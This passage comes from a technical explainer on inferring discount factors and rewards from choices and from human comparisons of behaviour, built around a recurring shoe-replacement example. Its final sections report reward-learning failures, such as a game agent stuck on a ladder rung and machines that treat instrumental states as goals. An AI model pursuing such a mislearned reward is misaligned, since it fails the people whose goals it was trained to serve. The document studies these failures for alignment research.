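The version published in 2015 also had a mathematical problem. Its proposition that such data almost always determine all three numbers is void, as Abbring and Daljord (2019) showed in *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”*. The proof relies on a theorem that holds for almost all conceivable datasets, with exceptions allowed for a vanishingly small share. But the model has more equations than unknowns, so the datasets it can generate are themselves a vanishingly small share and could all be exceptions.

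In a simple example from Abbring and Daljord, a model has two unknowns, a₁ and a₂, and predicts that three measurements will all equal a₁ + a₂. It has more equations than unknowns, so it counts as identified in the proposition's sense, but no data could separate a₁ from a₂. κ and δ could still be identifiable in the mammogram model, and Abbring and colleagues think they may well be, but the published proof doesn't establish it.

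Their own result covers sophisticated people. If the researcher knows two pairs of states between which the present reward of some action doesn't change, then, apart from certain degenerate cases, only finitely many combinations of κ and δ fit the choices. A three-period example shows why. In period 2, only period 3 lies ahead, so the researcher can infer only the product κδ from choices. In period 1, the person weighs period 3 by κδ² but knows that their period-2 self will weigh it by κδ, and this disagreement lets the researcher separate κ from δ.

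In practice, choices separate present bias (κ) from standard discounting (δ) only weakly. Abbring and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, each with a million people who had κ = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. The estimates of κ and δ were spread along the curve where κδ = 0.4. The estimates of the product were much more precise, and a model without present bias gave a discount factor of 0.40. They also applied the method to households' margarine purchases, but the posted version omits the estimates of present bias because the underlying data have not been cleared for release.

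Other researchers get further by assuming more:

- Tsubota proves that κ, δ and the rewards each have a single possible value if the person is sophisticated, the problem has a last period, rewards don't change over time and certain actions bring equal present rewards. Tsubota assumes sophistication because the data don't show what people expect their future selves to do.
- Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting Using a Terminating Action*, use an action that ends the problem for good, such as dropping out of school. For sophisticated people they need four consecutive periods of data. For fully naive people they need the final three periods of the problem.

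Buying running shoes has no last period, and the only action that ends the problem is giving up running. Wang and colleagues also describe a result by Heidhues and Strack showing that, if the distribution of a task's payoffs is unknown, we generally can't infer anything about people's time preferences from when they choose to complete it.

Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals more directly. People who know they are present-biased may want to restrict their own future choices, even if doing so brings them nothing today. For example, a runner might sign up now for a pair of shoes to be delivered and paid for next month, with no right to cancel. Someone without present bias would have no reason to give up that right. However, ordinary purchase records don't include choices like this.

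### Inferring preferences from inconsistent people

Computer scientists have tried to infer the bias and the preferences together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, start with the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that predicts this person's behaviour perfectly might still represent them as valuing smoking.

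Their method starts with many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how randomly they choose, how steeply they discount, and whether they are naive or sophisticated. It simulates how each would plan and uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them best explain the observed actions.

In their main example, a person walks through a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. A naive walker who prefers the vegetarian café takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in and eats there. A sophisticated walker with similar tastes takes a longer route to avoid the shop. In both cases the route reveals the bias. Someone who wanted doughnuts all along would have gone straight to another branch closer to the start.

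When one walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once, the method gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and modelled the café visit as random. The 0.59 is not far above even odds, and it rises if the observer starts by assuming that highly random behaviour is less likely.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations for the two routes. Participants gave their highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the naive route and avoiding temptation for the sophisticated one. They had already seen the walker go to the café twice, which made temptation an easy explanation to think of. The experiment shows that the method's inferences are much like people's, but not that either are correct, since a fictional walker has no true preferences to check them against.

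Purchase records are less informative than these routes. If a naive runner plans every month to buy shoes the next month but never does, the record shows only that the runner kept the old pair.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in inverse reinforcement learning generally, softmax choices leave the reward as undetermined for naive and sophisticated people as for ordinary discounters. The observer can still assign any potential to each state and find a reward that fits the choices. The proofs cover problems that must end within a fixed number of steps.

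The consequences are worse, however, if a machine then plans for the person with an ordinary discount factor γ. If the person's weight on the next period, relative to the present one, differs from γ, then for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies at γ. This is true in any environment where some action affects the chance of reaching some state. For the runner with κ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the relative weight is 0.63, so a machine that plans with 0.9 could choose the wrong policy even with unlimited data. Setting γ to 0.63 wouldn't be safe in every environment either, because the runner gives a reward two months away a weight of 0.567, and the machine would give it 0.397.

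The theorem allows the reward to be any function. If replacement always costs the same and wear has a plateau, far fewer rewards fit the runner's choices, and all of them have the same last step of wear. But even if a machine that buys shoes for the runner had the exact reward, κ and δ, it would still have to decide which of the runner's conflicting preferences to act on. In the example where a purchase costs 1.7 and brings 2 a month later, the runner, when asked a month ahead, wants the machine to buy, but when the day comes, wants it not to.

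## What other restrictions separate present from future value, and what does each assume?

The plateau works because two pairs of shoes can differ today and still lead to the same future. Most other methods do the reverse and use situations in which the present reward is the same but the future differs, as Fang and Wang did with mammograms. These methods assume that some variable affects the future but not the present reward. Economists call this an *exclusion restriction*, because it excludes the variable from the present reward. Abbring and Daljord mention a study of textbooks in which Chevalier and Goolsbee assumed that a book's expected resale price affects students only later, when they sell it.

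### Same present, different future

Suppose that shoes stay as good as new in their second month and lose 1 of reward from the third month on. For a runner with a δ of 0.9 who pays 1.73, solving the model gives replacement probabilities of 20%, 30% and 54% at d = 1, 2 and 3. An observer who knows that the first step of wear is zero can put this into the earlier formula:

0 = D(1) − D(2) − δ[log p(3) − log p(2)]

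The log odds of keeping fall by 0.526 between the first month and the second, and log p rises by 0.585 between the second and the third. Dividing the fall by the rise gives a δ of 0.9. This runner is more willing to replace the older pair because it is about to wear out, whereas a myopic runner would treat the two pairs alike.

The accuracy of the estimated δ depends on the assumption about the second month's wear. If that wear actually lowered the runner's reward by 0.1, the same choices would imply a δ of 0.73, and if it lowered the reward by 0.526, they would imply that the runner was myopic.

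A plateau that lasts until the runner replaces the shoes cannot identify δ. Shoes that are three and four months old then give the same present reward and lead to the same future, so both sides of the equation are zero. Abbring and Daljord suggest a flat stretch in Zurcher's operating costs as a possible restriction for the bus engines, though they consider it questionable. It would identify δ only if costs changed again after the flat stretch.

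Magnac and Thesmar's Proposition 4 is a general result of this kind. It compares the two plans mentioned earlier, which are to take some action now and the reference action next period, or to take the reference action both times. If the plans differ in value by the same amount in two states, δ solves a linear equation, which has one solution as long as the future differs enough between the states. For the runner, both plans end with a new pair, so the assumption is only that wear is the same at two durations. But in most problems the two plans leave the person in different positions, so the assumption is partly about future value, and Abbring and Daljord find it hard to think of natural experiments that would satisfy it.

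A simpler assumption is that the present reward is the same in two states or for two actions. Applied researchers usually have this assumption in mind, even when they cite Magnac and Thesmar. For example, Bayer and colleagues assumed that a neighbourhood's past amenities help people predict its future but don't affect how pleasant it is to live there now.

The simpler assumption may leave more than one possible δ. The observed difference in log odds equals δ times the difference in future value, but future value also depends on δ, so a small δ with a large difference can give the same product as a large δ with a small difference. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, with three states and two actions, the log odds differ by 0.04, and δ could be either 0.34 or 0.95. Under Magnac and Thesmar's assumption, the same data would give a δ of 0.31.

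Abbring and colleagues later showed that the number of solutions can't exceed the number of states. If repeating the reference action for ρ periods wipes out the effects of earlier choices, at most ρ values of δ remain. Replacing shoes does this in one period, so the runner's equation has a single solution. All these results require the observer to know the reference action's reward, at least up to a constant.

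Adding an exclusion restriction makes the model testable. If no δ in [0, 1) solves the equation, the restriction or some other part of the model is wrong.

### Assumptions about the shape of the reward

Sometimes an observer can't say that two rewards are equal but can say which is larger, or how the reward function curves. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) turns such assumptions into equations and inequalities for δ. The straight line assumed earlier for shoes gives an equation. Inequalities usually leave a range of possible values for δ.

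In the original shoe example, the first step of wear was 0.753 − 0.281δ and the last was 0.5. If we assume that wear never slows down before the plateau, the first step can't exceed the last, so δ must be at least 0.9. This rules out myopia without assuming that wear follows a straight line. If we assume instead that wear never speeds up, δ must be at most 0.9, and the runner could still be myopic.

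The assumption that shoes never improve with age did not, on its own, narrow the range of δ in that example, but it does when the shoes stay good for two months. The first step is then 0.526 − 0.585δ, which is negative for any δ above 0.9, so the assumption rules out those values. The limits fall exactly on the true value because wear is even in the first example and the first step is exactly zero in the second. In general, they would be looser.

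Hao and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. The true δ is 0.95. They report that assuming profit rises with productivity limits δ to between 0.1 and 0.95, and that an assumption about curvature narrows the range to 0.69 to 0.95.

These ranges are inconsistent with the example's profit function. Profit depends on productivity z through e^z(0.5 + w), where w is another market condition. One of the three values of w is about −1.12, and at that value profit falls as productivity rises, which violates the assumption. The method returns the true profits when δ is set to its true value, 0.95, so a correct calculation would have excluded 0.95.

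They also report that δ can be recovered from the assumption that entry costs are the same in good and bad markets alone. But in their model, a firm already in the market and one outside it face the same future once they make the same choice under the same conditions. The difference in their log odds therefore equals the entry cost whatever δ is, as with switching costs between brands, so assuming that this cost is constant can't identify δ. Their other equation, which assumes that profit is linear in w, doesn't have this problem.

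### When past choices limit future options

Suppose a popular restaurant is more likely to turn people away if they ate there in both of the last two weeks. Two people with the same tastes can both get a table tonight, but only one ate there last week. The meal is worth the same to both, but for the one who ate there last week, going tonight makes it harder to get a table next week. If that person goes less often, they must be looking ahead.

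Schiraldi and Levy (2020) prove in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that differences like this identify δ, as long as the available options depend on at least the last two choices. If the restaurant's options depended only on the most recent choice, last week's meal would no longer matter after tonight's choice. Both people would then face the same future after the same choice, and a myopic person could produce the same behaviour.

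An advantage of this approach is that researchers can sometimes observe which options people had, whereas they can't observe whether two rewards are equal. But the approach also assumes that past choices don't affect the present reward. If people avoid a restaurant because they ate there last week and are tired of it, researchers will wrongly conclude that they were planning ahead.

Schiraldi and Levy also claim that the same data determine every action's reward up to a single constant, even if the reward of a reference action isn't fixed. This can't be right with several states, because potential shaping leaves every choice unchanged, whichever options are available.

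A further theorem extends the result on δ to rewards that depend on past choices. As stated, it doesn't hold for the original shoes, because every δ fits the runner's choices even though wear depends on the last two decisions and replacing the shoes always costs the same. The observer would also need to know how a past decision changes the present reward in a case where it changes the future too. For the shoes, knowing the first step of wear would be enough.

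### Fixing the reward of one action

Inverse reinforcement learning more often starts from a known δ and tries to recover the whole reward, usually with a known reward for one anchor action in each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows how the calculation works when that reward is zero. Under softmax choice with σ = 1, the value of each state satisfies

V(s) = −log P(anchor|s) + δ Σ p(s′|s,anchor) V(s′)

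This is like a Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action, with −log P(anchor|s) as its reward. V is the only unknown, so the observer can solve for it, calculate the continuation value of every action and subtract it.

The lecture note calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because no choice data can contradict it. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". Both are right, because an assumption that always fits the data can still lead to wrong inferred rewards and wrong predictions about new environments.

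A more flexible version fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state instead of a single action's reward. Rawat and Rust credit van der Laan and colleagues (2026) with the condition that the average reward under some known rule for choosing actions is zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) lets the observer choose both the weights and the value of the average in each state. Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor, while equal weights and an average of zero make the rewards in each state sum to zero.

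The table applies three such assumptions to the original runner, using the correct δ of 0.9. It shows how much the reward for keeping shoes falls relative to the reward for replacing them:

| What the observer fixes | From d = 1 to d = 2 | From d = 2 to d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing always brings 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Keeping and replacing average 0 | 0.725 | 0.500 |
| Keeping always brings 0 | 0.950 | 0.500 |

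Only the first row is correct for both steps, because the true cost of replacing is the same at every duration. The last row describes the runner who doesn't mind wear but likes replacing old shoes. All three rows give the same second step because shoes at d = 2 and d = 3 lead to the same futures. Because of this plateau, neither a wrong anchor nor a wrong δ changes the comparison.

#### An option to leave for good

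The best anchors come from knowledge of the situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of readers of serialised fiction, who must pay for some episodes and can stop at any point. Lee and colleagues set the reward for stopping to zero and assume that a reader who stops never returns, so the total value of stopping is also zero.

By the softmax formula, this makes the value of each point in the story −log of the probability of stopping there, whatever δ is. Suppose that 10% of readers stop before one episode and 20% of those who continue stop before the next. The second point then has a value of 1.61. The log odds of continuing at the first point are 2.20, which is the reward of reading that episode plus the discounted value of reaching the second point. The episode itself is therefore worth 0.75 if δ is 0.9, 1.39 if δ is 0.5, and 2.20 if readers are myopic.

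Lee and colleagues included the text of the chapters in the state and estimated the rewards with neural networks. Their simulations suggest charging for the most engaging chapters and leaving weaker ones free, so that readers keep going through the weaker ones. This result assumes that the value of stopping is the same throughout the story. If readers who stop later have found another serial they would rather read, the estimates will count some of that serial's appeal as a weakness in this one.

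### When rewards depend only on the state

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (Fu et al., 2018), described earlier, learns a reward g and a potential h together. It uses a network to distinguish the machine's moves from the expert's by comparing the exponential of the combined score from g and h with the machine's probability of making the move.

On its own, this doesn't separate g from h. Fu and colleagues therefore assume that the reward depends only on the current state, make g depend only on the state too, and assume that transitions are deterministic. Any two actions in the same state then bring the same present reward, so the log odds between them must equal δ times the difference in value between the states they lead to. This determines h up to a constant. Subtracting the terms in h from the log probabilities of the expert's actions leaves the true reward, also up to a constant.

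Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had stated one of their conditions too loosely. The comparisons must connect all the states, which they don't if, for example, every action by day leads to night and every action by night leads to day. We could then add c to every daytime reward and subtract c/δ from every night-time reward without changing any behaviour. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition and extend the result to uncertain outcomes, provided there are enough actions with sufficiently different effects.

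An observer can't use this method to test whether someone is myopic, because it assumes that they aren't. A myopic person whose reward depended only on the state would have no reason to prefer any action and would choose them all equally often. The observer also can't infer δ from the choices and must know it beforehand, because every δ above 0 fits them under some reward.

But the assumption can conflict with the data. Keeping shoes leads to the plateau from both d = 2 and d = 3, and replacing them leads to d = 1. If the runner's reward depended only on the shoes they had, they would replace shoes at the same rate at d = 2 and d = 3. The actual rates of 38% and 50% rule this out. As Rawat and Rust point out, rewards in economic problems nearly always depend on the action, since buying something costs money.

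### Watching the same reward in two settings

An observer can look for more varied behaviour instead of assuming more about the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour from two settings is usually enough to recover the reward up to a constant. The settings may differ in their transitions or in their discount factor δ, but the reward must be the same in both and the observer must know δ for each.

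For example, the running club's promise of a new pair next month makes the continuation values equal, so the log odds of keeping the shoes at d = 1, 2 and 3 become 1.73, 1.23 and 0.73. These are the present rewards of keeping them relative to replacing them. Without the promise, the log odds at d = 1 and d = 2 are 1.253 and 0.5. The differences, 0.477 and 0.730, are the discounted value the runner loses by starting next month at d = 2 or d = 3 instead of d = 1. Dividing by a known δ of 0.9 gives undiscounted losses of 0.530 and 0.811.

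The observer can now check whether the cost of replacement is constant instead of assuming it. The total value of replacing shoes is V(d) + log p(d). Between d = 1 and d = 2, V falls by 0.530 and log p rises by 0.530, so replacement costs the same at both durations.

If δ is unknown, this last step fails. With a δ of 0.5, the first loss in value would be 0.954, and replacing shoes in their second month would have to cost 0.42 more than replacing new ones. These values fit both settings too. To recover δ, the observer must either assume again that the replacement cost is constant or run an experiment that changes the future in another way.

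Two settings that differ only slightly can satisfy the theorem, but Cao and colleagues note that the calculation is then unstable, so small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the inferred reward. The people making the choices must also understand how the settings differ. If half the club's members don't believe the promise, their choices will partly reflect the future the observer thought had been removed.

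Cao and colleagues show that an observer can infer the reward without a second setting by comparing choices made at different distances from a known end. This assumes that rewards stay the same over time and that the observer knows δ and what the final state is worth. The agent must also be able to reach every state, and its actions must have varied enough effects.

#### People who plan different distances ahead

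Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both rewards and δ. To see why this might help, suppose one runner considers only this month and another considers this month and the next. They have the same reward, with a constant replacement cost, and the observer knows how far ahead each one looks.

When the shoes are at d = 2, the first runner's log odds of keeping them are 1.23, which is the present difference in reward. We can also calculate from this runner's replacement rates that having shoes at d = 3 in a final month is 0.77 worse than having them at d = 1. The second runner's log odds of keeping shoes at d = 2 are 0.54, so taking next month into account lowers the log odds by 0.69. Dividing 0.69 by 0.77 gives a δ of 0.9.

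The calculation relies on the two runners having the same reward. If the second runner minded wear more, the observer would mistake that for planning. The observer also has to know both runners' horizons, which may be realistic for machines whose designers set them, but people rarely state theirs.

### How the assumptions compare

The restrictions differ mainly in what the observer must already know. In this table, "whole reward" means the reward of every action, up to a constant or a chosen zero point.

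| What the observer assumes | What this recovers | Must δ be known? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states lead to the same future (as on a plateau) | Part of the reward | No | The effect on the future hasn't ended |
| A present reward is the same in two states | δ, sometimes several values | No | The states also differ in present reward |
| Two plans differ equally in value in two states | One value of δ | No | The difference includes future value |
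| The reward has a known shape | δ or a range for it | No | The reward curves another way |
| Options depend on the last two or more choices | δ | No | Past choices also change present reward |
| One action's reward, or an average, is known | Whole reward | Yes | The known reward really varies by state |
| Leaving for good has zero value | Value of each state, and whole reward if δ is known | Only for the reward | People return, or have varying alternatives |
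| Rewards depend only on the state | Whole reward | Yes | Actions have costs of their own |
| The reward is the same in two settings | Whole reward | Yes | The settings are too alike, or people misunderstand them |
| People with the same reward have different known horizons | δ and the reward | No | Their rewards differ |

Most methods that recover δ require some prior knowledge of the present reward, and most that recover the whole reward require a value for δ. An observer could combine two methods by using an exclusion restriction to find δ and then an anchor action to find the rest of the reward. Any error in δ would then carry over into every reward calculated in the second step.

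The table describes what each method can do with perfect knowledge of one person's choice probabilities. Most don't solve the problem of pooling short records from people with different tastes, which the paired histories were designed to avoid.

### Field estimates of how far people look ahead

In practice, exclusion restrictions often come from prices that depend on past spending. Abbring and Daljord describe a study by Finkelstein, Einav and Schrimpf of Medicare Part D, the American government's drug insurance programme. Patients in the data paid 25% of their drug costs while those costs totalled between $275 and $2,510 for the year, then the full cost until the total reached $5,726.

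A myopic patient would cut back on prescriptions only after spending passed $2,510, where the price rises. A forward-looking patient who was close to that amount late in the year would cut back sooner, because another prescription would bring the higher price closer. The restriction assumes that a drug is worth the same to a patient who has spent $2,000 as to one who has spent $2,400. That may be false, because people who spend more are often sicker. Even if it holds, Abbring and Daljord's theorem guarantees only that the discount factor can be narrowed to a limited set of values.

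Rossi studied a petrol company's reward scheme, in which customers exchanged points for gifts. Customers bought petrol more often as they got closer to having enough points for a gift. If points don't affect the present reward of buying petrol, this suggests that customers looked ahead and discounted a distant gift more than a near one. But customers who drive a lot also collect more points, so the observer has to allow for lasting differences between customers. Some people may also enjoy getting close to a target, which would be a present reward.

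A contract or pay period that ends can provide similar information. Yao, Mela, Chiang and Chen (2012) argued that customers' choices of mobile phone plan in the final period reveal present rewards, because there is no later period to consider. Once those rewards are known, choices in the previous period reveal δ. Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir (2014) applied the same idea to salespeople's pay. The method assumes that present rewards are the same in both periods, so it would go wrong if, for instance, selling became harder towards the end.

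According to Hao and colleagues, most studies assume an annual δ between 0.9 and 0.99, but several that estimate it find values below 0.9. Those with lower estimates include both of these studies, De Groote and Verboven's study of green technology adoption, and more recent work by Kong and colleagues. De Groote and Verboven used regulatory changes that affected households' future expenses but not their current ones.

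Estimates of δ for different periods aren't directly comparable. A δ of 0.9 a year describes a fairly patient person, but 0.9 a month amounts to 0.28 a year. Fang and Wang's estimate for mammograms, 0.72 over two years, comes to 0.85 a year before allowing for present bias.

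## Does the confound also affect rewards learned from people's comparisons?

So far, the observer has inferred people's preferences from their actions. An observer can also learn what someone prefers by showing them two recordings of behaviour and asking which is better. This helps when people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, and learning from comparisons is one of the main ways developers train language models.

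Each recording shows a *stretch* of behaviour, which passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T while someone or something takes actions a₀, a₁, …, a_(T−1). The usual method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, assumes that people add up the rewards within each stretch:

G = r(s₀,a₀) + δr(s₁,a₁) + … + δ^(T−1) r(s_(T−1),a_(T−1))

They then prefer stretch A to stretch B with probability

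P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp[G(B) − G(A)])

An algorithm looks for the reward that makes people's answers most probable. Most of this work sets δ to 1 within a stretch.

If people judged this way, comparisons would remove the confound, because G contains no continuation value. Skalse and colleagues relied on this assumption when they showed earlier that comparisons of parts of histories can determine the reward of every possible transition.

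But the formula ignores where each stretch ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and the other has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first car's stretch has the higher summed reward, since only the second car's includes a penalty for damage, yet most people would prefer the second.

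### Three ways to judge a stretch

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, meaning how much each action loses compared with the best available one. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people add the value of the final state to the summed reward. With discounting included, the three scores are:

| People judge by | Score of a stretch |
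|---|---|
| Summed reward | G |
| Final value | G + δ^T V(s_T) |
| Regret | −Σ δ^t [V(s_t) − Q(s_t,a_t)] |

If each action has a certain outcome, Q(s_t,a_t) is r(s_t,a_t) + δV(s_(t+1)). Putting this into the last row makes the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

score by regret = G + δ^T V(s_T) − V(s₀)

Without chance, this differs from the final-value score only by the value of the starting state. With chance, the two also differ because luck doesn't affect regret. Someone who judges by regret would think buying a lottery ticket was a mistake even if it won.

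The scores also define V differently. In the regret model, V is what the best policy would actually achieve, while Marklund and Van Roy let V be whatever the person expects, right or wrong.

Now suppose we show the runner from the earlier sections two one-month stretches that start with shoes at d = 2. In one, the runner keeps the shoes, and in the other, the runner replaces them. By summed reward, keeping is ahead by 1.73 − 0.5 = 1.23. By either of the other scores, it is ahead by only 0.50, because it leaves the runner with older shoes. (These figures use the runner's own V and assume that the answers are as noisy as the purchases.)

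In the runner's actual purchases, the log odds of keeping are also 0.50. One-month comparisons from a shared starting state therefore give the observer no information beyond what the purchases already provide. An algorithm that assumes summed reward would interpret 0.50 as the present reward, just as the myopic reading does.

### How people judged a delivery van

To find out which score describes people best, Knox and colleagues needed to know those people's rewards. They recruited 143 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a game in which a van drives around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road. Coins add $1 and roadblocks subtract $1.

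After playing the game, each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of stretches, most of them three moves long. The researchers dropped 58 workers who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The other 50 gave 1,812 preferences.

| Model | Prediction error (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
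| Summed reward | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Any weights on starting value, summed reward and final value | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts better than summed reward, though neither predicts well. The last row is the most informative because its weights are fitted to the data. With the weight on summed reward set to 1, the final value gets 0.94 and the starting value −0.53. These workers therefore cared almost as much about where a stretch left the van as about what happened during it, and they allowed for where the van started about half as much as the regret model assumes.

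The researchers also learned rewards from the answers and tested how well a van would drive with them, on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is perfect. With the first 1,437 preferences, the regret model scored 0.999 and the summed-reward model scored −12.7. This gap is weak evidence for regret because the summed-reward model failed for another reason. If two stretches are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward of every move doesn't change which has the higher sum, but it can make driving around forever look better than arriving. When the researchers included stretches that ended early, both models learned to drive almost perfectly from the full dataset.

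### When an algorithm mistakes an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward, it learns the *advantage* of each action, Q(s,a) − V(s), and treats it as a reward. An action's advantage is the negative of its regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

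Treating advantages as rewards is harmless if the algorithm learns the advantages exactly. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so the machine can never get a total above zero, and it gets zero by always taking the best action. It therefore has no future value to count twice, whatever its δ. The reward log P(a|s) was safe in the original environment for the same reason.

But a learned advantage is only approximate, so its highest value in a state may not be zero. Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated answers in 90 small grids. They predicted that the machine would loop forever if it could earn a positive total by doing so, and that if every loop had a negative total, it would head for an ending even when it shouldn't. Treating the advantage as a reward changed performance in 75 of 1,080 runs, 73 of them in the predicted direction. The differences disappeared when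 the researchers shifted the learned advantages so that the best action in every state had a value of exactly zero.

The shift matters because the algorithm can add any number k(s) to the total value of every action in state s and still fit one-step comparisons from that state equally well, as it can with ordinary choices. If k(s) is −V(s), the learned scores are advantages, and planning with them is harmless. If k(s) is zero, the scores are total values, and a machine that plans with them double counts the future, like the company that bought too many shoes. The k(s) that the algorithm ends up with depends on how it represents the reward.

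### Means mistaken for ends

A common choice is to let the reward depend only on the state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that this can fail badly. They assume that people judge a transition by the value V of its final state, and that the algorithm fits summed reward to unlimited comparisons of single transitions from a shared state. If the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals V up to a constant. It therefore doesn't separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else.

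Their main example has three states:

- A *common* state, with a reward of 0. Trying to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε each period.
- An *instrumental* state, with a reward of −1. The machine can stay there or move on.
- A *terminal* state, with a large reward M. It always leads back to the common state.

A machine with the true reward passes through the instrumental state as quickly as it can and earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per period, which is about 1.12 when M = 20 and ε = 1/15. The instrumental state has a high value because it leads directly to the terminal state, so a machine that mistakes this value for a reward stays in the instrumental state forever and earns −1 per period, the worst possible average. For this ε, this happens whenever M is above about 1.08.

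Marklund and colleagues also consider partial confusion, where the learned reward mixes the true reward with V. They prove that any fixed share of V, however small, causes the same failure if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Solving the model with M = 20 and ε = 1/15 shows that a share of about 13% is enough.

They identify two properties that make an environment this sensitive. It has highly rewarding states that the machine can't visit often, and it has valuable but unrewarding states that the machine can visit often. The runner can have new shoes in any month, so the first property is missing, which helps explain why double counting harmed the runner only modestly.

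Something similar happened in a real experiment in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained a machine to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward learned from people. The player must cross a ladder to reach a key, but the machine climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from transcripts of professionals. Asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a good first step, so the learned reward favours it. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the machine might keep asking for one minute instead of building up to longer periods.

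The theorem about small shares of V covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their exact definition of a mixture is too strict for real settings. Their result also seems to conflict with the finding that mistaking an advantage for a reward is mostly harmless. The two cases differ because an advantage subtracts the starting state's value, V(s), so a machine gains nothing by staying in a valuable state, while a reward equal to V gives it that value again in every period.

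### Comparisons with the same beginning and end

An observer can avoid having to know how people judge by choosing which stretches to show them. Take two stretches, A and B, of the same length T, in an environment where actions have certain outcomes. By regret, the difference between their scores is

G(A) − G(B) + δ^T [V(end of A) − V(end of B)] − [V(start of A) − V(start of B)]

The final-value model leaves out the last bracket, and the summed-reward model leaves out both. If the stretches start in the same state and end in states of equal value, both brackets are zero. All three models then give G(A) − G(B), so they predict the same answers.

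This is the counterpart of the plateau restriction. The lengths must match because otherwise the same final value would have a different weight in each stretch. Only the regret model needs a shared starting state. Marklund and Van Roy use stretches that end in exactly the same state, and the extension to value-equivalent states follows from the formulas above.

For the runner, compare "keep this month, replace next month" with "replace in both months". Both end with a new pair. The table gives the lead of the stretch that starts with keeping:

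| Shoes at the start | One month, by summed reward | One month, by final value or regret | Two months, by any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 1.73 | 1.253 | 1.73 |
| d = 2 | 1.23 | 0.500 | 1.23 |
| d = 3 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |

The observer learns from the last column that replacement costs 1.73 and that each step of wear costs 0.5. Without knowing δ, the observer could learn only the cost of the last step from purchases. The running club's promise of new shoes gave the same numbers, but here no promise is needed, because the observer can ask about the two plans that Magnac and Thesmar compared.

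As with purchases, the runner can be wrong about the future as long as they expect the same future from both endings. That assumption is easy to justify when the endings are identical.

#### What matched comparisons leave open

The second purchase replaces an older pair in one stretch than in the other, so the calculation still has to assume that replacing shoes costs the same whatever their age. The runner who doesn't mind wear but likes replacing old shoes would give the same answers. In general, potential shaping adds the same amount to two stretches that share a beginning and an end, so matched comparisons can't detect it.

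To tell these two runners apart, we could ask them whether it is better to replace a new pair or a worn one. Both stretches end with new shoes. If the runners judge by summed reward or final value, the original runner is indifferent, and the runner who likes replacing old shoes prefers to replace the worn pair by 1.45. If they judge by regret, they give the same answer, because regret adjusts for the starting state. The workers in the delivery study adjusted for it about half as much as regret does, so answers to this question would be hard to interpret.

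Matched comparisons can also reveal a discount factor. If the shoes start new, "keep, keep, replace" and "keep, replace, replace" differ only in the second month, when the shoes are at d = 2, so the runner's preference is 0.9 × 1.23 = 1.107. Dividing this by the 1.23 from the table gives a δ of 0.9. But this δ is the weight the runner gives to later months *within a recording*. Someone watching a short recording may weigh every part of it equally and still be impatient when spending their own money.

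#### What matching costs

Most pairs of stretches don't match. From any given starting duration, the runner has eight possible three-month plans, which make 28 pairs. In seven of these pairs, the shoes end at the same duration. The plateau adds one more pair, "keep three times" and "replace, then keep twice". From d = 2, these plans end at d = 5 and d = 3. The observer can therefore use 8 of the 28 pairs.

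Matching pairs are rarer in larger environments. Marklund and Van Roy simulated people who compared short random walks on a grid of 25 squares. Two such walks end on the same square 4% of the time, and share both their starting and ending squares less than 1% of the time. An observer would have to construct matching pairs rather than wait for them to occur by chance.

Matching the endings within each pair can be worth the effort, because the final value makes the reward harder to learn. In the simulation, when no pair shared an ending, an algorithm that estimated r and V together needed about 15,000 comparisons to recover the reward with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying V by up to eight slowed learning considerably. Using pairs with the same ending sped it up, most of all when V was large.

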